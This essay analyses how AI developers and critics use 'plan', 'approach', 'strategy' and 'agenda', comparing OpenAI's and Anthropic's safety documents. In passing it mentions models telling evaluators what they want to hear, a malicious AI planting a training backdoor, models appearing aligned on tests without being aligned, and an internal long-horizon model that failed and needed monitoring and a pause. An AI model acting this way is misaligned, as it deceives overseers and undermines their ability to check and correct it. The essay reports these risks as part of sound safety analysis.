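# How "plan", "approach", "strategy" and "agenda" are used in AI safety debates

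## What the four words ordinarily mean

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, publish documents about how they mean to keep those models safe. The three most relevant here, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use different terms in their titles, such as "approach", "core views" and "strategy". Critics answer that the developers have no plan. The two sides disagree partly about AI and partly about what the word "plan" means.

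In these documents, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) calls an AGI "misaligned" if its goals are very undesirable from a human point of view, and argues that AGIs will likely have such goals unless people take substantial action to prevent this.

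OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published in August 2022 by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposes building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. That December Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, praised OpenAI for having a plan and making it public, though they disagreed with its content. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up the praise in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022). However, Leike, Schulman and Wu call their text an approach, never a plan. They use "plan" only once, as a verb, in a sentence about giving outside researchers access to a future model.

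Other people renamed the proposal too. Someone reposted the text on the forum LessWrong as *OpenAI's alignment plans*. An online question-and-answer entry describes it under the heading *What is OpenAI's alignment research agenda?*, and a commenter under Bensinger's post doubted that OpenAI's leadership endorsed it "as a strategy". So people used all four words for the same proposal. A person who claimed to work at OpenAI also used "plan", hoping in the comments on *OpenAI's alignment plans* that "we can come up with a more robust plan".

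### Plan

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of planning that treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action. His later article *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) summarises the account and begins with two reasons why people plan ahead rather than make each decision when it arises. Deliberation takes time and other resources, which limits how much of it anyone can do at the moment of action. People also need to coordinate, both with others and with themselves over time.

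His example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday. He has not decided how to get from the hotel to the airport, but he still has a plan, and his spouse can already arrange to meet him. The unfinished plan also sets a problem (how to reach the airport) and excludes some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to see a friend then. He can still take a cab or a bus, and can choose between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

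Bratman requires a planner's plans to be consistent with one another and with what the planner believes. He also requires the planner to fill in the means, at least as far as the planner believes "is now required" to do what he plans. The word "now" matters because some steps can be worked out later. Someone going abroad can leave the route to the airport until the weekend, but usually has to arrange a visa earlier. A missing step is therefore a fault only when too little time remains to work it out. Two people who agree on every line of a plan can still disagree about whether it is too sketchy, because they expect the deadline at different times.

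Plans also have what Bratman calls stability. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one knows now, a comparison Bratman thinks can mislead. People who constantly reopen their plans lose most of the benefit of having them, and reopening a plan also unsettles other arrangements that already depend on it. Suppose someone going to the theatre finds that the tickets cost more than expected. The case for going is now weaker, but whether to reconsider depends on whether the likely gain is worth the trouble. If going turns out to be impossible, rationality does require a rethink. Short of that, Bratman accepts that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention one would have dropped on reflection. A review of his later essays, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, says that once someone adopts a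 plan, giving it up takes a special reason.

A published plan is valuable to the people who rely on it mostly because it is stable. They may presume that the organisation will do what it wrote, or can say what changed. The analogy is imperfect because Bratman describes individual agents, while a company may contain many people with different plans and no agreed one. In 2022, Soares guessed that this was true of Anthropic and DeepMind.

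### Strategy and approach

Richard Rumelt, who studies business strategy, argues in *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011) that a strategy should contain a diagnosis of the difficulty, a guiding policy for dealing with it, and a set of coherent actions that carry out the policy. A list of ambitions fails this test because it doesn't identify the obstacles and so gives no reason to do one thing before another. Rumelt describes the guiding policy as an overall approach to the obstacles in the diagnosis, so on his account an approach is one part of a strategy.

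The US military distinguishes strategy from plans differently. Joint Publication 5-0 is its doctrine for planning operations that involve more than one service, and the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines strategy as "a prudent idea or set of ideas" for using the instruments of national power to achieve objectives. Plans translate the broad intent of a strategy into operations. Staffs work through strategic guidance, concept development, plan development and plan assessment, generally in that order, though they often do them simultaneously to save time.

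The doctrine also includes the term "operational approach", which means a commander's broad description of what the force has to do to get from the present situation to the desired one. Producing this description is a normal stage of planning, but nobody could move a battalion with it alone, because planners still have to work out the forces, timing and supplies.

Rumelt counts concrete actions as part of a strategy, while military planners leave much of the action to the plan. But both treat a strategy as a choice about where effort should go, with a reason behind it, and the word has this meaning in most AI safety documents.

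"Approach" is harder to define, because in civilian English it also means a manner of working. Leike, Schulman and Wu write that they take "an iterative, empirical approach", in which they try to align capable systems, see what works, and refine their methods. An approach of that kind has no last step and no date by which it can be judged to have failed. The military term, however, implies that a plan will follow. Readers can't tell from the title alone which kind of approach an AI developer has published.

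### Research agenda

A research agenda is a list of questions or problems to work on, with reasons for choosing them. Science funders and alignment researchers both use the term this way. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, a MIRI staff member explained that the institute had years earlier diversified away from its "Agent Foundations agenda", a group of theoretical problems about how reasoning agents work. They added that Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers involved, saw his later work on these problems "less as a discrete agenda" than as a cluster of related confusions. A set of interesting problems seems to need some selection and order to count as an agenda.

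The exchange also shows that an organisation can have an agenda without a plan. When asked about MIRI's organisational plan for solving alignment, the staff member replied that it did not currently have one. Its researchers were pursuing several lines of work, and it helped fund outside ideas that had "even a tiny scrap of hope", but none looked promising enough for the whole institute to commit to it. Nobody there thought it odd to have research directions without a plan. The staff member did think a plan was crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, but MIRI was not one of them.

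### One hospital, four documents

Suppose a district hospital hears in October that a new respiratory virus is spreading two countries away.

A hospital's managers might publish a one-page approach to controlling infection: keep infected patients apart from the others, test early, and change procedures as evidence comes in. A nurse could then fairly complain if the managers put infected and uninfected patients in one ward, but not if an isolation wing opened late, because the managers had given no date for it.

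A strategy would start from a diagnosis, for example, that the hospital will run out of nurses before it runs out of beds. The managers would conclude from this that they should postpone routine surgery, retrain the theatre nurses for intensive care, and turn down an offer of extra ventilators. Staff could then use rota figures to dispute the diagnosis. If the managers bought the ventilators in January after all, staff could ask what changed their minds.

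In the everyday administrative sense, a plan is specific enough that checking whether people followed it is almost mechanical. Under a hospital's outbreak plan, for example, the head of surgery cancels routine operations within 48 hours of the tenth confirmed case, and the east wing opens at twenty cases. The pharmacy keeps six weeks' supply of masks, and ambulances divert to the city hospital if more than 15% of the nurses fall ill. Anyone with a calendar and the relevant counts can see whether the managers kept to the plan.

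The hospital's infection researchers write a research agenda. They list the questions they want to answer, such as whether the virus spreads through the air in corridors, how long recovered patients remain infectious, and whether cheaper masks would work well enough, and they explain why these questions come first. A funder can hold them accountable for working on the questions and reporting the results, even if the result is that they still don't know. If a patient catches the virus in a corridor, the hospital may be at fault, but the infection would hardly be a failure of the research agenda.

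A well-run hospital would probably want all four documents, and none is a defective version of another. The plan may even have to come after the agenda, since the pharmacist can't sensibly order masks until someone knows which ones work. A hospital that has published only an agenda by October may be doing the right things in the right order if the virus arrives in April, but it is in trouble if the virus arrives next week.

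### A minimal and a full sense of "plan"

Many people would also use "plan" for a shorter document that falls between the one-page approach and the document with dates and thresholds. The hospital's director might write: "We intend to isolate every case in the east wing. This assumes that we have a working test by December and never more than forty cases at once. Without a test, we will isolate everyone with a fever. Above forty cases we don't yet know what to do, and we will decide in November." This has no staff rota or budget, and it leaves open what to do above forty cases. But the staff know what the director intends, and they can question the assumption that there will never be more than forty cases at once.

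In the minimal sense, a plan is a written statement, possibly with branches, of what an organisation intends to do and the assumptions behind it. Bensinger asked for something close to this. He accepted branches and let developers keep sensitive details vague, and he thought a plan was valuable because it stated the crucial assumptions in one place.

In the full sense, a plan is a document with a defined goal, ordered steps, measures of progress, resources, dates and contingencies. A frontier developer's plan must also extend to handling superintelligence safely. This much stricter standard helps explain how the commenter who doubted the leadership's endorsement could also object that OpenAI's proposal was "not a plan at all". Yudkowsky and Soares could say that OpenAI had a plan in the minimal sense, and the commenter could deny that it had one in a fuller sense, without contradicting each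 other on that point.

Many real documents and statements fall in between. In July 2023, Leike described a new OpenAI effort in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. The effort had a goal (solving the alignment of superintelligence), a deadline (mid-2027) and resources (20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far). A plan in the full sense also has ordered steps, measures and contingencies, which the effort may or may not have had. Leike called it "a general overall plan of how we want to approach" the problem, using two of the four words. A few months earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used "planning" rather than "plan" in the title of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The text does refer to "our plans", as a passage quoted in the discussion of Soares's *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*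 shows, and adds that OpenAI would change them significantly if the balance of benefit and harm from releasing its models shifted.

The main documents in the dispute, by date:

- August 2022: *Our approach to alignment research*. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, OpenAI.
- December 2022: *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. Rob Bensinger, for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI.
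- February 2023: *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Sam Altman, OpenAI.
- March 2023: *Core views on AI safety*. Anthropic.
- March 2023: *Some high-level thoughts on the DeepMind alignment team's strategy*. Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, DeepMind.
- July 2023: *Introducing Superalignment*. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI.
- April 2025: *An approach to technical AGI safety and security*. Rohin Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind.

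## OpenAI's 2022 "approach to alignment research"

OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, by Leike, Schulman and Wu, on 24 August 2022. They want to build an AI system that can take on the remaining alignment problems, and they think existing alignment ideas are probably good enough to build it.

The proposal has three "pillars". One is training on human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and OpenAI trains the model to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI was already doing this with InstructGPT, a class of models derived from its language model GPT-3. People preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger, and the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

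This works only while people can judge the answers. A person may miss flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model could learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. OpenAI therefore also wanted to train models that help people evaluate other models. People checking summaries found 50% more flaws on average when they had a model's critical comments.

The remaining pillar is to train AI systems to do alignment research. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it, until the systems did "almost all of the cognitive labor". Leike, Schulman and Wu write that there is no known "indefinitely scalable solution" to alignment, meaning one that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one is probably very difficult. They aim instead for "a more pragmatic approach", which is to build a system that makes faster and better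 progress on alignment than people can. In that passage "approach" contrasts with "solution", and they don't discuss whether to call the work a plan.

"Our approach to alignment research" ends with five limitations. OpenAI was putting too little into research on robustness (whether models behave well under unusual or hostile conditions) and interpretability (what goes on inside a model). AI assistants could amplify their own subtle biases or vulnerabilities. If AI progress came in sudden jumps, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not carry over to AGI. The hardest problems might have nothing to do with the training signal, which the work tries to improve. And the weakest model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it wasn't properly aligned. In response to the first limitation, OpenAI invites suitable readers to apply for a job, but it doesn't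 explain what it would do about the other four.

### Counting the words

The counts below cover every form of each word in the main text, so "plans" and "planning" count as "plan". They exclude titles, captions, menus and footnotes. The right-hand column gives the same counts for Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

| Word | August 2022 post | February 2023 post |
|---|---|---|
| approach (noun) | 5 | 0 |
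| approach (verb) | 0 | 0 |
| plan (noun) | 0 | 3 |
| plan (verb) | 1 | 2 |
| path (noun) | 2 | 1 |
| strategy | 0 | 0 |
| agenda | 0 | 0 |

The one "plan" in the 2022 post is the verb in the sentence about giving outside researchers access to a model.

Leike, Schulman and Wu use "approach" in several senses. In the first paragraph it means a way of working, described as "iterative" and "empirical". A little later it refers to the technical content, engineering a training signal that still works for very smart systems. The "more pragmatic approach" is something OpenAI wants to build. The other two uses refer to the whole proposal, once as an "approach towards aligning AGI". Because the word also covers what OpenAI intended to do, a reader can't dismiss the approach as only a style of working.

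One of the two uses of "path" also refers to the proposal ("the path laid out here"). A path has a direction and an order, so this is the closest the text comes to calling the proposal a plan.

### The case for the label

Neither the post nor Leike's later defence of it explains why OpenAI chose the word "approach", so the best case for that choice has to come from how they describe the work.

OpenAI was running experiments, and what it did next depended on the results. It expected the approach to change as it learned more about how AI develops. A branching plan can cover problems that people foresee, but OpenAI also expected some that would be "entirely new". Most of the later methods were supposed to come from AI systems that didn't exist yet, and OpenAI admitted it didn't know when models would become capable enough to contribute.

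The post is also narrow in scope. It sets aside the question of whom AI systems should be aligned to, though it calls that question important to OpenAI's mission, and it gives no rule for when OpenAI would hold back a more capable model. Any company plan for AGI would have to deal with both, so "approach to alignment research" is a fair name for the post.

This is a strong argument against calling the post a plan in the full sense, with dates, measures and contingencies. It is a weaker argument against calling it a plan in the minimal sense, because the post states what OpenAI intends to do and some of the assumptions behind it, such as that alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to produce.

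Leike (2022) gave a fuller defence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, posted on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 5 December. He writes that he used to picture a once-and-for-all solution, until large language models changed his mind. He now thought people needed only a "minimal viable product", an automated researcher that speeds up alignment work. It would not have to be fully aligned. It could know nothing of biology or physics, have no internet access or lasting memory, and let people set the goals. He thought a general-purpose agent that acts in the world like a chief executive would be much harder to align.

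Leike also explains that working iteratively requires a basic system that at least barely works and a proxy metric, a number that stands in for what researchers care about and shows whether a change was an improvement. OpenAI had both for several smaller problems. It could train a chatbot, ask people which version they preferred, and adjust the training. It could also measure how much time and effort testers needed to get past its safeguards. But Leike concedes that OpenAI had not yet set itself up to iterate on aligning AGI, and that its current metrics would not track progress all the way to that goal. The iterative method, which best justifies the word "approach", was therefore in place only for the smaller problems.

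The automated researcher is useful only if people can check its work. Leike argues that evaluating is usually easier than producing. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build. For research, he cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Writing a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours, while its four reviews might take 12 hours in total. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, however, and most authors presumably weren't trying to hide flaws from them. Leike accepts that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to check. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the technique would miss it.

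He adds that if alignment research were no easier to check than to do, purely human research would struggle too, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else. That is a fair reply to people who prefer human researchers, but it leaves open what OpenAI would do if reviewing the AI's work turned out to be too hard.

Leike was careful about how much the early results proved. He said researchers were playing the game "on easy mode" because AI systems weren't yet smarter than people, and researchers might still fail when they were. He still held this view years later, when Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quoted him as saying that models "aren't really superhuman yet".

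Leike's vocabulary is a little looser than in the August post. In the body of the defence he calls OpenAI's work an "approach" three times and a "strategy" twice. He uses "agenda" for other people's research on embedded agency (how to reason about an agent that is part of the world it acts in), and "planning" only for a kind of reasoning an AI might do. "Strategy" suits the defence well by Rumelt's test, because Leike diagnoses a difficulty (nobody knows how to find a complete solution) and uses it to explain why OpenAI should focus on automating research and evaluating the results.

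### How readers renamed it

"Plan" quickly became a common word for the proposal on alignment researchers' forums. Someone with no connection to OpenAI, who had seen Altman tweet the link, reposted the proposal as *OpenAI's alignment plans*. Two later posts that link to Rob Bensinger's challenge, dated 10 and 30 December 2022, are both titled *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.*, from January 2023, assessed the "alignment research approach" against a management checklist for goals. An undated explainer, *What is OpenAI's plan for making AI safer?*, uses "plan" in its title and "basic approach" in its text.

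Most of these writers seem to have treated the words as interchangeable. Rob Bensinger uses two of them in one sentence, writing that Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with OpenAI's "proposed approach" but think it very important that OpenAI "has a plan". Leike, replying under that post, neither adopted the word "plan" nor objected to it. He said he would be excited to see more critiques of "our approach", and used the same phrase when he linked to his reasons for optimism about it.

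The new name changed what people asked for. In the comments on *OpenAI's alignment plans*, someone asked for OpenAI's plan for inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a model ends up with the goals its training was meant to produce. The commenter who claimed to work at OpenAI pointed to a blog post by Leike. The reply was that Leike "hasn't specced out his plan". Another commenter then supplied a plan with two steps. First, OpenAI gets fairly narrow systems to help with research, even though nobody can fully trust them. Then researchers use those systems to solve inner alignment and everything else. The commenter said they couldn't speak for OpenAI, but the two steps set out an order for the work more plainly than Leike, Schulman and Wu had.

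Whoever shared Leike's defence on LessWrong kept the word "approach" when adapting its title to *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, but the questions underneath were still about a plan. One reader thought alignment would require progress in philosophy and asked whether OpenAI had "any backup plans" if AI turned out to be bad at it. Someone, apparently Leike, replied that he was less optimistic about philosophy because philosophical arguments are harder to evaluate, but that he doubted many new philosophical problems needed solving to prevent the most serious risks. He didn't offer a backup plan, and the reader asked again.

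Another commenter there doubted whether even "approach" was always deserved. He pointed out that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, has plausibly sped up alignment research by 20%, yet nobody calls its product roadmap a plan to solve alignment. If OpenAI's systems made researchers about 20% more productive, he would favour them but wouldn't call them a "plan" or an "approach to alignment" either. Leike, Schulman and Wu were aiming much higher, since they wanted to hand nearly all alignment research over to AI. But the commenter expected AI that can do good alignment research, rather than just help with it, to arrive too late for anyone to rely on it much, and if he is right, the post describes little more than a useful tool.

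The commenter under Bensinger's post who called the proposal "not a plan at all" suggested the name "meta-plan" and paraphrased the proposal as building an AI to make people smarter and then trying again. "Meta-plan" is probably the most exact of the new names, because the proposal's central step is to build something that will work out the remaining steps.

### Labels in OpenAI's later texts

Six months after OpenAI published its approach, *Planning for AGI and beyond* described much of the same work as a plan. Altman writes that "our plan in the shorter term" is to use AI to help people evaluate complex models, and in the longer term to use it to help come up with better alignment techniques. These are two of the three pillars of the August approach. OpenAI evidently had no policy of avoiding the word "plan".

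The phrase "planning for" in the title suggests preparation more than a finished plan, and the text roughly fits that. Altman intends to release a series of gradually more powerful systems and learn from each, because he assumes that a gradual transition to AGI is safer than a sudden one. This is enough for the minimal sense of "plan". But he warns that the best decisions depend on how the technology develops, which makes "planning in a vacuum very difficult". He promises to change plans if releasing models does too much harm, but doesn't say how anyone would tell when that had happened. He wants public standards for when a company should stop training a model, but proposes none. One reader in the discussion of *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* described this as a "continuous deployment plan" that was subject to big changes.

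By July 2023, when Leike told AXRP about a "general overall plan", the work on superintelligence had a deadline and a share of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI later gave dates for automated research again, without calling them a plan. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research* records an October 2025 livestream in which OpenAI gave internal targets of an AI research intern by September 2026, which the company has since said it achieved, and an AI researcher by March 2028. The speaker added that OpenAI "may be completely wrong" about them. The targets concern AI research in general, so they only partly answer the question of when models would be able to help with alignment, which Leike, Schulman and Wu couldn't answer.

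In March 2025 OpenAI chose a more modest title, *How we think about safety and alignment*, and it fits the content. OpenAI opens by calling the document "a current snapshot of the principles that guide our thinking" and adds that it isn't certain everything it believes is correct. OpenAI also says it used to imagine AGI arriving in one discontinuous moment and now sees continuous progress. That change was at least two years old by then, since Altman had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".

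A statement of how a company thinks can still affect what it does. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the post. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that the post subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In 2022 Leike had put the burden of proof on developers, who must always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned. If Brundage read the post correctly, it reversed an important rule even though it doesn't claim to set any.

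Readers relabelled this text too. Fortune described it as a post about OpenAI's "approach". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called it a philosophy, praised its five core principles and asked the other major developers for similar documents. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post found in the text "an AI control agenda for their future superalignment plans". AI control means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

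OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, is closer to an incident report than to the general statement its title suggests. Its subtitle is "What internal use of a long-running model taught us about safety." OpenAI had given some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It also began to monitor the model's whole course of action on a task and gave users more control, then restored limited access. This response applied the working method of the 2022 post to a real failure. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a model.

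OpenAI has also used other labels. Its *Research and releases* page describes a text on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, as "initial guidelines". In *Our principles*, another general statement, OpenAI says under "Adaptability" that it expects to update its positions as it learns more, and promises to be open about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. Leike, Schulman and Wu warned readers in 2022 that their approach would change, but did not promise to announce the changes.

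## Anthropic's 2023 "core views" and its doubts about plans

OpenAI warned in 2022 that its approach would change as it learned more. Anthropic made a similar point more bluntly in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. The document explains why Anthropic expects rapid AI progress, what could go wrong and how it chooses its research, and it endorses the saying "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless".

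Anthropic's "core views" describes what the company intends to do as well as what it believes, although the title suggests a statement of belief. In the introduction, Anthropic says it wants to explain "our strategy and goals", and a paragraph later it announces a summary of "our own approach to AI safety research". It also writes of developing a "research program" and of taking a "portfolio approach", by which it means spreading research over several scenarios for how hard AI safety turns out to be.

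The counts below leave out headings and footnotes, and "planning" has its own row because Anthropic treats it so differently from "plans".

| Word | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| approach | 12 | 1 |
| plan | 3 | 3 |
| planning | 3 | 0 |
| strategy | 6 | 0 |
| agenda | 0 | 0 |

"Approach" is clearly the most common term, and it also appears in two headings. Of its twelve uses, five refer to Anthropic's safety work as a whole, five to particular techniques, one to its work on social impacts, and one to matters such as corporate governance and hiring. Only one of the six uses of "strategy", the promise in the introduction, refers to Anthropic's own strategy. The other five refer to what a learner or an AI system might do.

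The word "agenda" never appears, although a large part of the text amounts to one. Anthropic lists six research directions and explains why it thinks each is worth pursuing. One is mechanistic interpretability, reverse engineering a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems enough accurate feedback when people struggle to judge their work. A funder could hold Anthropic to this list.

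### "Plans are useless"

All three uses of "plan" as a noun are in two consecutive sentences. Just before them, Anthropic argues that methods for detecting and reducing safety problems "may be extremely hard to plan out in advance" and will need repeated trial and revision. It then quotes the saying and applies it to itself. It might have a plan for the next steps in its research at any given time, but it has "little attachment" to such plans, which are "more like short-term bets". It admits it therefore can't guarantee that its current line of research will succeed.

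Anthropic quotes the saying without naming a source. People usually credit it to Dwight Eisenhower, who used it as US president in a speech to the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on 14 November 1957. The Eisenhower Library gives his words as "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", and he said he had heard them long ago in the Army. Anthropic's version is closer to one in Richard Nixon's *Six Crises* (1962), but with the two halves swapped. According to the quotation site WIST (2010), Nixon quoted Eisenhower as having found that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable".

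*Plans are worthless, but planning is everything* (Hely, 2019) retells the story Eisenhower used to illustrate the saying. Before the First World War, American officers trained on maps of Alsace-Lorraine. Reformers decided that the region had nothing to do with American forces and switched to maps of a place in the United States. A few years later the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine.

Shtar's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything* quotes the next part of the speech. Eisenhower said that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it won't happen the way anyone planned. He said the first thing to do is take all the plans off the top shelf, throw them out of the window and start again. But people who haven't been planning can't start to work, "intelligently at least".

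So Eisenhower assumed that plans had already been written. His saying warns against trusting old plans, and does not excuse an organisation that never wrote any. The benefit it describes also goes mainly to the planners, who understand the situation better when an emergency comes, and much less to outsiders. If Anthropic's researchers have a plan "in mind" and change it next month, they may well be wiser for having made it, but nobody outside the company can criticise the plan's assumptions or rely on what the company intends. In Bratman's terms, a short-term bet is too unstable for other people to plan around.

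### The case for holding plans loosely

Anthropic still has good reasons for its doubts. It argues that there are too many possible AI systems, failures and remedies to sort through "from the armchair". Researchers who tried would probably focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. As an example, Anthropic points out that researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that local minima might prevent neural networks from learning. (A network is stuck in a local minimum if every small adjustment makes it worse, even though a much better setting exists further away.) Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, took them by surprise. Researchers following a detailed safety plan from those years could have spent their budget on the wrong problem.

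Anthropic also thinks that many of its most serious concerns might arise only in systems near human level. Some remedies need large models too, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model partly on feedback that an AI gives according to written principles. In 2023 nobody could test such remedies on the systems where those concerns might arise. A plan could have listed them as later steps, but with little basis for predicting when they would be ready or whether they would work.

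Anthropic also thinks making AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. A plan that relies on improving existing training methods would suit an easy problem but could be disastrous if the problem is impossible. A plan that relies on stopping AI development would give up large benefits if the problem is easy. With so little evidence either way, it makes sense to work on several approaches and keep checking how hard the problem is.

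This is a strong argument about research methods, and Anthropic applies the saying only to research. It doesn't rule out a company deciding in advance what it will do with a model it has found to be dangerous. In the same way, the hospital's head of surgery can decide how many cases will make her cancel operations even if the pharmacist doesn't know which masks work. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, since earlier in the same text it urges AI companies, policymakers and civil society to put "very serious effort into research and planning" for AI that transforms society. Quoting the saying as proof that Anthropic rejects plans altogether therefore overstates what it means.

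### Three scenarios and a promise

The text also contains something that looks much like a plan. Anthropic divides the range of difficulty into three scenarios and states its role in each.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely sufficient; the main risks are misuse, automation and shifts in power | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms, perhaps turn to helping policymakers |
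| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI | Gather evidence that safety techniques can't work and sound the alarm |

Anthropic subdivides these scenarios further. In "medium-easy" scenarios, it expects to make progress by improving techniques like Constitutional AI, while in "medium-hard" ones, interpretability seems its best bet. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the world might put its effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

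Although Anthropic called plans useless, its 2023 "core views" are a plan in the minimal sense, and a fuller one than OpenAI's 2022 post. OpenAI's critics had praised the company for having a plan, but in that post Leike, Schulman and Wu gave no response to most of the ways they said their approach could fail.

Anthropic also plans to make "externally legible commitments", which outsiders could check. It would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it can meet safety standards, and it would let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. It gives no date beyond "in the near future". Six months later it released its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a later statement on the Paris AI summit, it described the policy as its version of the "safety and security plans" that more than 16 companies had agreed to follow.

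### Which scenario?

The weakness of the three branches is that Anthropic gives no clear way to tell which one it is on. It offers no probabilities for the scenarios and no result that would rule one out. It says that a failure to develop better safety techniques would be a key sign that the problem is insoluble, but it doesn't say how many techniques would have to fail, how badly, or by when. Without those details, a researcher who believed in the intermediate scenario could always argue for more time.

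Success would also be hard to interpret. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If its work on oversight goes well, it expects to produce models that appear aligned even under very hard tests. That could mean either that the problem was easy or that a model had learned to behave well on the tests without being aligned. Anthropic thinks that telling these cases apart would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability and barely possible with other methods. It calls its interpretability work "a big, risky bet". Interpretability might provide the missing test, but it could not yet do so in 2023.

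For now, Anthropic's rule is to act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario unless it has sufficient evidence that it isn't. Anthropic doesn't define "sufficient", and it isn't obvious what the rule requires of a company that trains frontier models. Taken literally, it might mean not training more capable ones. Anthropic argues that safety research needs access to such models, concedes that this could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and calls the result "a balancing act".

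The word "portfolio" understates this tension. An investor can hold shares and bonds at once, and the shares don't make the bonds riskier. Anthropic can likewise study interpretability and Constitutional AI at the same time. But it can't both train a more capable model and hold off from training it, and if the pessimistic scenario is true, the training that would help in the other scenarios adds to the danger. So besides a portfolio, the company needs a rule for when to stop. In March 2023 it had only announced that it would write one.

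### Amodei's three-step plan

By 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was using the word "plan" without any reservations. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wanted to "begin making a battle plan" against the risks of powerful AI. In September he proposed a "three-step plan" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). By pacing he means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and letting outside evaluators confirm this, without halting training. He names the steps as follows:

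1. **Embedded Evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training.
2. **Democratic Coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
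3. **Global Coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Embedded Evaluators is the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Most of the plan therefore depends on organisations he doesn't run. The steps are three levels of cooperation, which he lists without dates. He also calls them a "framework" and writes of a "pacing strategy". "Framework" is probably the better name, since he says the steps don't have to be taken strictly in order.

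Amodei hasn't contradicted the 2023 saying, because the earlier text was about how to do safety research and his essay is mainly about who should slow down and who should check. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he lists areas of work for the extra time, including alignment, interpretability and testing. That list is closer to an agenda. He still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious extent. Studying their alignment risks, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, this supports the case against detailed research plans in 2023, though it is also a convenient conclusion for someone whose company was building larger models then.

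Anthropic soon acted on the first step. On 15 October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, much the same access as its own staff. Reuters reported the terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

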